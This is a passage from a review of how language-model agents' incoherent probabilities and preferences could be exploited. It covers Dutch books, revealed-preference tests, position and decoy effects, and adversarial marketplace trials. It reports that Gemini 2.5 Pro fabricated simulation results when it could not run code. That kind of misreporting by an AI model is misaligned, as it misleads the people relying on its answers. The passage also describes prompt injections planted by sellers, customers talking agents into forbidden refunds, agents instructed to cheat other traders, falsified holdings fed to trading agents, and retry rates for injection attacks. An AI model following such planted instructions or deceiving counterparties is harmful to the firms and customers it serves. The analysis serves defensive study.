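Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models follow Bayes' rule when they get new evidence. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's earlier probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

In one task, the model had to identify which of four invented proteins a single measurement came from. The prompt stated how measurements were distributed for each protein. The correct probabilities were 0.967 for the first protein, 0.033 for the third, and almost zero for the other two. Gemma, answering without written reasoning, gave 0.643 and 0.357. Those add up to one, so nobody could make a Dutch book against them. But a bettor who did the calculation could profit on average by paying 64p for tickets that pay £1 if the first protein is correct, since each is worth about 97p.

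With reasoning switched on, Gemma got the probabilities exactly right. Harder versions of the task have no simple formula and require a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but could not run code, so it made up simulation results. In one case it gave a probability of 0.847 for a protein when the correct value was 0.261. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and answered 0.266.

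Reasoning and code therefore remove calculation errors, including some that repeat, but they do not ensure that answers from separate chats are consistent. In the Dutch-book test, the two reasoning models still contradicted themselves when each question had its own chat.

### Why wording might matter so much

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows how disagreement among the writers of a model's training text could by itself make the model's stated probabilities depend on how a question is worded. Suppose half of the training text comes from writers who assert a claim and half from writers who deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. If writers who assert the claim produced 60% of the text in the first style and 40% of the text in the second, a perfect predictor will give the claim a probability of 60% when the question is in the first style and 40%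 when it is in the second.

Each answer is a correct prediction of what such an author would write. But a bettor can sell the agent a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true for 60p in one style and buy it back for 40p in the other, for a sure profit of 20p. More data of the same kind would not help, because authors who write in the two styles differ in how often they say the claim is true. This deliberately simple example shows how a stable decision rule can give different prices for the same bet, though later training may weaken the effect.

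Dragonevskiy then measured the gap in small models. He read the probabilities directly from the models' scores for the first word of the answer, so sampling noise did not affect them. A bettor could exploit the differences between Russian yes-or-no questions and English true-or-false ones for an average guaranteed profit of 0.151 per unit staked against Qwen2.5 1.5B, 0.021 against the 3B version and 0.064 against the 7B version. The 7B model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities but much less consistent about which of two mountains was higher.

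The study has a single author and has not been peer-reviewed, and its models are far smaller than those firms now use as agents. Reading the first word is also a fragile method. Dragonevskiy had to discard an early run because one answer option began with the same letters as the Russian word for "true", which reversed some of the results.

### Correcting the answers

If several answers contradict one another, software can replace them with the closest consistent set. If "closest" means the smallest total squared change, this always reduces the total squared error. For example, the agent that gives 0.55 for "late" and 0.55 for "on time" has a total squared error of 0.505 whichever happens. Changing both answers to 0.50 reduces the total to 0.500 in both cases.

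Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster on this principle. It asks a model some related questions, finds the consistent prices that a bettor would move the market to, and gives the new price as its answer. Using GPT-4o mini, it became more consistent on the rules it corrected for, but it did not reliably improve on other rules or become more accurate.

The system could also still contradict itself. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system corrects the first answer to about 0.55 by comparing it with the second, and the second to about 0.65 by comparing it with the third. The two corrected answers are as far apart as before. Repeating the process several times reduced the contradictions further in tests, but every round requires more queries.

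Corrections of this type remove contradictions within one set of answers, whether they come from noise or wording. They do not remove a bias that all the answers share, and they cannot protect an agent from bets on questions outside the set. They may also make individual answers worse. Dragonevskiy corrected the answers of an untrained Qwen2.5 1.5B and found that the share of answers on the right side of 50% rose from 53% to 61% for claims paired with their negations, but fell from 50% to 47% for paraphrases.

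According to Andrews, *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, 2025) showed that language models can be exploited directly, by building Dutch books from their incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their intransitive preferences. Andrews and Sarkar cite it for its proposed repairs. Forcing a model's preferences into one ordering would stop a broker from leading it through a cycle of trades, but would leave it just as exposed to anyone who profits from errors in that ordering, such as an expensive supplier that the model consistently ranks too high.

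### Training models to be coherent

Training can change the decision rule so that the model needs no correction afterwards. One option is to reward accurate forecasts and expect coherence to improve as a result. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on how events turned out, and that this reduced its violations of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, though the training did not target consistency.

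A squared-error reward would penalize all three kinds of error. The average squared error of a forecast is the square of its bias, plus the variance of its answers, plus a part due to chance in the events themselves. Systematic bias raises the first term, and sampling noise raises the second. Wording dependence also adds to the error, but only if training includes the phrasings that cause it.

The other option is to penalise contradictions directly. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using their linear program as a reward for groups of related answers, though they have not tried it. Dragonevskiy did something similar on a small scale, training Qwen2.5 1.5B to answer factual questions with an added penalty equal to the profit of the best two-ticket bet against the model.

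In the first four runs, the typical profit from betting on a claim and its negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but half of the runs went wrong. Some models learned to answer 50% to everything, while others gave confident answers that were consistent with one another but bore little relation to the truth. Both behaviors avoid a Dutch book, so a penalty on contradictions alone does not discourage them.

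Dragonevskiy then added a second penalty, on the squared error of answers to claims whose truth he knew. Eight of ten new runs met his standard for stability. The table compares ordinary training on facts, training with only the squared-error penalty added, and training with both penalties.

| Training | Profit from negations (median) | Profit across question formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
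| With squared-error penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| With both penalties | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

In this experiment, rewarding accuracy did not make the models more consistent across formats. Consistency improved only when training penalized contradictions between formats. The penalty on betting profits reduced the models' dependence on wording without an obvious loss of accuracy. Models trained with both penalties answered 85% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83% for those trained on facts only.

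The method was less reliable on the 7B model, where one run in four collapsed. Dragonevskiy also found that, before he trained it, this model gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for nearly every answer, which helps explain why it had looked so coherent on some tests. Probabilities of 0 and 1 are coherent if they follow the logic of the questions, even when they are wrong.

He repeated the experiment on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and then asked about negations in a Russian phrase that had not come up in training. The typical profit rose from less than 0.00001 with the familiar phrase to 0.005 with the new one, compared with 0.126 for the model trained only on facts. A bettor who writes his own questions would look for such unfamiliar phrases.

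## Experiments on choices between options

A firm is more likely to ask its AI agent to pick a supplier or a fund than to state a probability. Economists have long tested whether people's purchases are consistent, and researchers now run similar tests on language models. A broker would struggle to find a cycle in many of these models' preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but whoever arranges the options can often decide a close choice.

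### Scoring two purchases

Suppose the paper firm has another agent that spends about £200 a week on boxes of pens and boxes of envelopes.

| | Price of pens | Price of envelopes | Agent buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £10 | £10 | 2 pens, 18 envelopes | £200 | £190 |
| Week 2 | £20 | £5 | 7 pens, 12 envelopes | £200 | £130 |

In week 1 the agent spent £200 on its order when it could have bought the week 2 order for £190. In week 2 it could have bought the week 1 order for £130, but it chose the week 2 order instead. If the agent always prefers more of either good, no fixed set of preferences explains both purchases.

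The pair violates the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Order X is "revealed preferred" to order Y if the agent bought X when Y would have cost no more, or if a chain of such purchases links the two. Under GARP, the agent must then never buy Y at prices where X would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function, a rule that gives every order a score, can explain them all.

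Afriat also proposed a measure of how severe a violation is, now called the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). It includes a comparison only if the rejected order would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent. Lowering e from 1 removes comparisons until the contradiction disappears, and the CCEI is the value of e at which this happens. Here the week 1 comparison is removed once e falls below 0.95, because £190 is 95% of £200. The agent's CCEI is therefore 0.95, compared with 1 for a consistent agent.

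Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead calculate what a trader could take. He buys each order at the other week's prices, for £130 and £190, and sells it to the agent at the prices the agent paid. With p for the prices and x for the quantities in each week, the money pump index is his profit as a share of the agent's spending:

MPI = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂) = (£10 + £70) / £400 = 20%

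The CCEI makes this agent look nearly consistent because it depends only on the smaller saving in the contradiction, the £10 in week 1. The money pump index also includes the £70 from week 2.

Andrews points out a worse problem with the CCEI: it can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose the agent had bought eight boxes of pens in week 2, spending £220. That order would have cost exactly £200 in week 1, so any value of e below 1 removes the contradiction. The CCEI is therefore 1, although the trader would make £90. Andrews shows that a researcher can avoid such ties by drawing the prices at random from a continuous range. The money pump index does detect this violation, but a small change in an order can change the index sharply. If the agent's order in week 2 had been slightly larger, it would have cost more than £200 in week 1, and the index would have dropped from 21% to zero.

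Echenique and colleagues applied their index to the grocery purchases of 494 American households between 1991 and 1993. Of these households, 396 violated GARP, but the index was typically about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month. Errors in the recorded prices could have accounted for violations of that size. Echenique and colleagues use a fictional trader to express inconsistency as a sum of money, and do not claim that anyone was taking money from these households.

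Neither index separates noise from bias. These two orders could have come from an agent that always favours whatever has become more expensive, or from one whose tastes vary at random from week to week. A researcher would have to offer each budget several times to tell the two agents apart.

### What a pass establishes

Andrews notes that if an agent's purchases satisfy GARP, no further test of the same purchases can show that they conflict with utility maximisation. But we can infer little from this about purchases the agent has not yet made, especially if the test was easy. Andrews reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues found average CCEI scores above 0.997 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, better than those of human subjects, but they used only two goods and a limited number of budgets.

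Passing a GARP test also doesn't show which utility function the agent maximises. An agent that spends its whole budget on envelopes, whatever they cost, satisfies GARP, but the supplier could charge it any price.

An agent can also have coherent probabilities and coherent tastes but fail to combine them. Andrews recommends a joint test by Echenique and Saito (2015), which checks whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function can explain all of an agent's bets. He knows of no one who has run it on a language model, but he cites Yamin and colleagues (2026), who found that models' stated probabilities do not fully explain their decisions. Correcting an agent's stated probabilities may therefore not improve its choices.

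### Twelve models choose between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning.

The study separates noise from bias unusually well. For the seven models with openly released weights, Buchanan and Foster read the exact probability of each answer from the logits and tried three wordings of the prompt. For the Claude and GPT models, they sampled each menu 20 to 50 times. They always presented the portfolios in both orders, and averaged out the effect of order before scoring most of the tests.

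All twelve models got a perfect score on the simplest test, favouring the portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. Three other scores appear below, each with a maximum of 1.

| Model | No cycles | Identical options treated equally | Odds unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
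| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

The first score is the share of three-portfolio chains in which the model's preferences did not form a cycle. It is close to 1 for most models, but Haiku's preferences formed a cycle in one in seven chains.

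For the second score, both options on the menu were the same portfolio. A model would score 1 if it gave each label half the probability and 0 if it always picked the same label. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1.

For the third, Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was worse than the other two on both return and risk. If this multiplies or divides the odds between the original two by a factor k, the score is 2/(1 + k), averaged over menus. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a factor of three, and Gemma 4's score to a factor of about 15. Chance variation also lowers this score somewhat for models whose probabilities had to be estimated from samples, but it can't explain the low scores of Gemma and Qwen, whose probabilities were exact.

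Buchanan and Foster's table only weakly supports their claim that a model which treats identical options unequally is also easily swayed by an extra one. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the scores for these two failures is about 0.24, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did as badly as possible on one and fairly well on the other.

### How wording changes a risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster summarise each model's preferences with a formula for risk-adjusted return:

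V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral. The difference is large enough to change decisions. Offered a fund with an 8% return and a 15% standard deviation, and another with 12% and 30%, Qwen 3 8B would favour the riskier fund and GPT-4o the safer one.

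This risk attitude is a coherent bias, and a seller who knows it can offer funds to match. With some models, the seller could also change the risk attitude by changing the format of the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B had a β of 0.0091 under the main prompt, but only 0.0002 when the same figures appeared in a compact list. The formula implies that it would choose the safer of the two funds under the first format and the riskier one under the second. Ministral would switch too. Gemma 4's risk attitude barely changed across the three prompts, so this weakness varies a lot from model to model.

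### What first place is worth

Buchanan and Foster say that the unequal treatment of identical portfolios has no economic consequence, because the agent ends up with the same portfolio either way. But their own appendix shows that position also decides choices between different portfolios. They counted how often each open-weight model picked the same slot after they swapped the two portfolios:

| Type of choice | Decided by position |
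|---|---|
| One portfolio better on both return and risk | 0% (0 of 1,260) |
| Higher return against lower risk | 14% |
| Portfolios of about equal value to the model | 42% |

A favoured position adds a roughly fixed amount to an option's logit, which can easily change the outcome of a close choice but cannot make a model prefer a clearly worse portfolio. Adding a decoy option works the same way. If a decoy triples the odds in favour of one portfolio, a model that chose it 50% of the time would choose it 75% of the time, whereas a model that chose the other portfolio 99% of the time would still do so 97% of the time.

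We can express the advantage of being listed first as an amount of return by dividing the position effect by the model's sensitivity to return. Being listed first had the same effect on Qwen 3 14B's choices as about 2.2 extra percentage points of risk-adjusted return. The figure was about 2.9 points for Gemma 2 and 3.6 for Llama 3.1 70B, while Gemma 4 slightly favoured second place, by 0.4 points. These are averages, and for Qwen 3 8B even the direction of the effect depended on which menus Buchanan and Foster used, so a seller would have to test the model on menus like his own.

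These results make the classic money pump hard to run. A broker would have to search many portfolios to find a cycle, and the cycles presumably occur where the model is nearly indifferent between the options, so the model would pay little for each swap.

But a broker who controls the order of the options can exploit an agent even if its preferences contain no cycle. Suppose an agent built on Qwen 3 14B holds one of two portfolios that it values equally, and the firm's software presents each swap as a new choice. The broker offers the other portfolio at a cost of one percentage point of return and lists it first. By the fitted formula, the agent accepts 68% of the time, compared with 12% if he lists it second. If the agent accepts, he can offer the original portfolio back on the same terms, again listed first. Buchanan and Foster's test for cycles does not detect this money pump, because it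 averages over both orders before comparing portfolios.

Even when the agent is nearly indifferent between two funds, its choice can matter to the firm, because one fund may pay the seller a much larger commission or suit the firm much less. A seller can also add a decoy at almost no cost by listing a worse version of something he already sells. He would have to test which decoys help him, because the published scores show only the size of the shift, not its direction. Experiments with simulated shops test more directly whether sellers could profit from position.

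### Installing a chosen risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 8B to adopt a risk attitude of their choice. For each training menu, they calculated how far apart the logits for the two answers should be under the chosen β, and adjusted the model's weights to bring the actual gap closer to that target. They also penalised the model for treating identical portfolios differently, for changing its answer when the labels swapped, and for shifting its odds when a worse portfolio appeared.

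They aimed for a β of 0.0001, almost neutral to risk, and in a separate run for 0.0045. On menus that the models had not seen in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. (The text says that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by the paper's own standard errors they lie outside. The misses are too small to matter in practice.)

Both trained models treated identical portfolios almost equally, with scores of about 0.99. Resistance to a worse third option was less reliable, rising from 0.920 to 0.948 in the nearly risk-neutral model but falling to 0.800 in the other. In earlier runs that concentrated on the risk attitude, the scores were only 0.355 and 0.587. Training an agent to share a firm's attitude to risk could therefore make the agent easier to manipulate by changing the options it is offered, unless the firm also trains it to resist this.

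The tests used the same kind of portfolio question as the training, so they don't show that the new risk attitude would carry over to, say, a negotiation about delivery dates. A dishonest developer could also use the method to give an agent a risk attitude that benefits whoever is selling to it, and tests of coherence would not reveal it.

### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues argue in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that language models form increasingly coherent values as they become more capable. They gave models forced choices between pairs of outcomes and checked whether a utility function could account for the answers.

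Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) dispute this in *Incoherent Values?* They acknowledge that the earlier work found preferences to be transitive and stable over repeated trials, but they object that a utility function fitted to a fixed set of choices may not predict new ones. (Repetition limits the part that noise can play. A good overall fit still leaves open whether the remaining errors come from noise or from the way the choices were presented.)

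For their own test, the researchers took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote six variants of each, three worse and three better. For a supplier, the versions might range from "usually delivers late" to "never delivers late". They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model that prefers a supplier to an alternative should still prefer it after the supplier improves. If the model prefers A to B, an improved A to A, and B to the improved A, its preferences form a cycle that a broker could exploit.

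When the models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. They did much worse when the steps were compared with the unrelated outcomes. Only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences showed a preference that never fell as the steps improved. That share ranged from 10% for a base model with no further training to 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

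A model can score high on consistency by ignoring the ladder as well as by ranking it correctly, because a flat sequence also passes. Ajayi and colleagues ran each comparison ten times in each order and combined the results. A model that always chose the first option would therefore pick each option in exactly half of the trials at every step, and would score 100%. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest consistency score, but it also had the lowest share of sequences with a statistically reliable upward trend, 58%. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning scored 25% for consistency, but 86% of its sequences had such a trend. Some flat sequences are reasonable, since an unrelated outcome may be so good or so bad that no step on the ladder would change the model's choice.

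Because the published scores combine the orders, they also can't be used to separate noise from the effect of position. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes noise less likely. They also argue that noise would have spread the failures evenly across subjects, but the failures clustered in religion and personal freedom. This second argument is weak because noise changes answers mainly when a choice is close, and some subjects may contain more close choices.

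GPT-5.4's scores did not improve steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the smallest version scored 25%, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. But these are three models from one family, and developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. The two papers may be compatible, because a utility function can capture a model's strong preferences well while the model still contradicts itself over small improvements, which are what a trader would offer.

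*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on moral choices at six levels of severity, presented in two orders. It analyzed each order separately, giving 60 sets of choices, and estimated how likely each answer was. In 36 sets, a single ranking of moral principles explained which answer was more likely. In only 8 did the model also follow its ranking with a probability of at least 90%. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets consistent with a single ranking and 6 also meeting the 90% threshold. No model was consistent in all 12. Estimating probabilities makes it possible to distinguish strong preferences from weak ones, but a statistical test is still needed to tell whether a cycle in the preferences is real or due to chance in the sampling.

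### Reasoning and mood

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparks of Rationality* that models without written reasoning often fail basic requirements of rational choice, and that models with reasoning do consistently better. They tested four axioms of expected utility. In one test, they asked the same question with the options in both orders and counted a change of answer as a violation. In another, they had the model choose between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. They raised the chance of winning $30 in steps of five percentage points and expected the model to switch only once.

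This result doesn't necessarily contradict Buchanan and Foster's, because the two studies treat order differently. Buchanan and Foster average out the effect of order before they look for contradictions, while Tak and colleagues count it as a contradiction. The same model could therefore do almost perfectly on Buchanan and Foster's test for cycles and badly on Tak and colleagues' test for order. Tak and colleagues always took the top-scoring token, so random sampling can't explain the failures. They varied the prompts but didn't report repeating identical ones in these tests, and a firm can't use their scores to judge how noisy the same model would be at a normal temperature.

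Reasoning doesn't always make models more consistent or less biased. Ajayi and colleagues found that it raised the consistency of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered that of GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the effect of an option's position grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first had been worth about 4.5 percentage points of return, and this rose to about 14. The results may differ because these four models reasoned only because the prompt told them to, whereas most of the models that improved in the other studies have a built-in reasoning mode.

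An order effect can also look like a preference. Tak and colleagues offered models a choice between a bet with known odds of 50% and one with unknown odds. Most models strongly preferred the known odds. The instruction-following version of Olmo 3 7B mostly followed the order of the options, but on average it appeared indifferent between the bets, as an expected-value maximiser would be. An overseer who saw only the average would have wrongly concluded that the model was using a sound rule.

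In the same study, Tak and colleagues found that a counterparty may influence a model's choices more by adding text to the prompt than by reordering the options. When the prompt told Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to act like a frightened person, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. When the prompt told it to act angry, it gambled more, even when it could have taken a sure sum worth more than the gamble's average payout. Reasoning was switched on in both cases, and the model used it to justify the mood it had been given. Scores on the axioms fell only modestly, so an auditor who tracked them would see little sign that an agent had begun to turn down sure sums for gambles worth less.

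Some researchers study the direction of a model's errors rather than whether its choices contradict each other. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin, 2026), a working paper that Buchanan and Foster cite, examines systematic biases across families of models.

Tak and colleagues found a directional error that a trader could exploit directly. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which protects them from being talked into pointless trades. All the models tested did the reverse when told they had just been given a mug or a notebook, naming a lower minimum selling price, on average, than the maximum they would pay for the same kind of item. If an agent will sell a mug for £9 and buy one for £12, a trader can buy its mug, sell it back and keep £3. The trader needs a separate conversation for each trade, but doesn't need a third option or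 a lucky draw.

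## Trials against adversaries and records of deployed agents

In the mug experiment, a trader could have made £3 from each round trip, but nobody tried. Trials with an active counterparty can show whether they find a weakness, what they gain from it, and whether the same move works again. If the move works only occasionally, the cause may be noise rather than a stable error.

### Sellers who reply first

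*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to test shopping agents. Each customer wanted a particular Mexican meal or building job. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received proposals and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran every experiment five times.

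All the models favoured whichever business sent its proposal first. That business won 60% to 100% of the time, while the third to reply rarely won at all. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first proposal in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, the least affected, chose the first contractor to reply 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. (Those rates would fit 9 and 2 choices out of 15, so the exact figures may be uncertain.)

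The agents' tendency to take the first offer is a stable weakness, and a seller needs only a fast server to exploit it. Laboratory tests had already found that the order of options can decide close choices, but a seller often has more control over how quickly he replies than over his place on a list. The rates don't show how much worse the first offer could be before an agent would wait for another, so they can't be converted into a loss per sale.

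A marketplace could remove the advantage by holding all proposals until a deadline and then showing them in random order. The agent might still favour the first proposal it sees, and its customer might still miss the best deal, but no seller could arrange to be first.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses lie in their descriptions. Some claimed false awards or invented reviews, others spread scare stories about competitors, and others planted text that looked like instructions to the customer's agent. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate, and planted instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. Although Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best, it was also among the models most biased toward the first offer, a weakness that testing only for manipulation would have missed.

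### Sellers who rewrite a listing

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a product's position on a web page is worth in price terms. They showed shopping agents mock pages, each with eight products in two rows of four. In hundreds of versions of each page, they shuffled the products and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels, then fitted a logit model to the agents' choices.

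If all the products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time. Moving that product to one of the middle places in the top row would raise this to about 25%. For Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it offset a price increase of about 17%. The doubling is probably an extrapolation beyond the price changes in the experiment, so it is better evidence of a large effect than of what a seller could charge.

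GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Sonnet 4 the two in the middle, and Gemini the third and fourth. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't remove the effect, and neither did replacing the web page with a plain text list. But an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller can't rely on such a bias to last once the developer changes the model.

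In a further experiment, Allouah and colleagues had another language model act for one of the sellers. They gave it data on how often the shopping agent bought each product and had it rewrite one product's description, telling it not to invent features. They ran 200 trials with the old description and 200 with the new one, using the same shuffled layouts for both.

| Shopping agent | Average change in share of sales | Largest change |
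|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 points | +15.4 points (toilet paper) |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.6 points | +21.8 points (mousepad) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.8 points | +23.6 points (phone cover) |

When the seller changed just the wording of the product description, only six of the 24 combinations of product and model showed a statistically significant change, but those six gains ranged from 9 to 23.6 points. Chance would produce about one significant result in 24 tests, so most of the six are probably real. Some of the gain may be harmless, because a clearer description can help a shopper choose well.

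The seller in this trial could not predict any single purchase, but a shift of 15 percentage points in the odds is worth a great deal over thousands of sales. An agent's randomness therefore gives no protection against someone who can change its probabilities.

### Customers who ask for more than they are owed

Companies that use language models for customer service face pressure from buyers instead of sellers. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 messages, ten for each of ten types of business, in which a customer tries to get something the rules forbid, such as an unearned refund, a free upgrade or another person's records. Five models, acting as the company's agent, each replied once to every message.

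Two of the five models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also scored all the replies, including their own, from 0 to 5. A score of 4 or more counted as a success for the customer.

| Model | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% |

Airline agents gave way 56% of the time and hotel agents 28%, while agents for the most resistant businesses did so 2% to 6% of the time. But each business had its own ten messages, so the airline's may have been more persuasive or asked for smaller favours. The agents also had no tools and could not pay refunds. An agent that promised something it could not deliver scored 4, so the rates measure willingness to concede. A company's losses would depend on what its software lets the agent do.

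Because every model answered each message only once, the rates don't show whether a tactic would work again. If Opus 4.1's 6.5% came entirely from noise, with every message equally likely to succeed, a customer who tried ten times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. If instead the same 6.5% of messages always succeeded and the rest always failed, resending a failed message would achieve nothing, but anyone who learned of a successful one could keep using it.

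*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives some evidence about repeated pressure from an experiment in which buyer agents bargained with a seller who begged for a higher price. An open Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters went over its budget in 7.81% of negotiations, which fits 40 out of 512. After training to negotiate, the model went over budget in only 0.20%, or one in 512, and captured far more of the available gains from trade.

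Begging worked on the untrained model only sometimes. If the successes were random, a seller who could restart the same negotiation ten times would have had about a 56% chance of at least one overpriced sale. But the successes may have clustered around particular products or budgets, and then a seller would have done better to look for those.

### Sellers who have nothing to sell

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulate a second-hand market in which agents trade for weeks and build up reputations. They first ran three markets, each with 100 agents built on a single model, for 30 simulated days. They then copied each market, switched 20 of the agents in each copy to a model under test, and let trading continue for another week. Depending on the copy, the 20 agents had either ordinary instructions or instructions to exploit the other traders.

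Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals went through even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. The share rose to 33.4% under instructions to exploit. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent per week, and most of the increase came from items the sellers had never held.

These buyers lost money because they confirmed purchases without good evidence that the goods existed. A seller can profit from that even if the buyers' preferences aren't cyclic and their arithmetic is correct, because he knows something they don't. Real swindlers depend on this kind of advantage, but philosophers exclude it from money-pump arguments.

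The 33.4% depends on both the sellers' willingness to cheat and the buyers' willingness to believe them. GPT-5.4 reached 55.5%, perhaps because it followed dishonest instructions more readily than the other models or lied more skilfully. The researchers ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once, so differences between individual models are less certain than the overall rise, which is based on 15 runs for each type of instruction.

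### False information for a trading agent

Some attackers can reach the data an agent relies on, as well as the offers it receives. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TradeTrap* on agents that traded shares in about 100 large American companies, using a replay of one October's prices. Each agent started with $5,000 and paid no trading fees. An "adaptive" agent chose which tools to use and when, while a "procedural" one followed fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution.

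| Interference | Adaptive agent's return | Procedural agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions altered | 7.81% → 0.89% | 0.91% → 0.57% |
| False trades added to its records | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| False report of current holdings | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

The last row shows how a stable rule can turn one false belief into a series of losses. Because of the false report, the procedural agent believed it still held a share it had already sold. Its rule made it sell again at each step, and because the simulation allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares), it built up a huge short position while the price rose. The adaptive agent received the opposite error and believed it held none of a share, so it kept buying and made more money than before because the price went up.

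Most of the other effects are harder to interpret because they come from a single month. The procedural agent's undisturbed return was 0.91% in two experiments and 0.99% in another, which suggests some variation between runs. A loss of 61% is plainly too large to be luck, but a fall from 0.91% to 0.57% could be partly luck.

These losses also measure harm to the agent rather than exploitability. The attacker doesn't receive the money the agent loses, and a $5,000 account is too small to move a large company's share price. To profit, he would have to take the other side of the agent's trades or know about much larger trades in advance. He would also need access to the agent's instructions, news or records, which an ordinary counterparty doesn't have.

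### When the attacker can try again

The theory of repeated offers suggests that retries can turn a small chance of success into a large one. The best measurements of this effect come from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, web page or message that the agent reads. For example, a supplier could hide an instruction to accept its offer in the text it sends to the paper firm's agent.

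If each attempt is an independent draw with the same probability of success p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table compares this formula with published results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. The others come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, as reported in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

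| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% (10 attempts) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63.0% (100 attempts) | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% (15 attempts) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% (15 attempts) | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% (15 attempts) | 3% |

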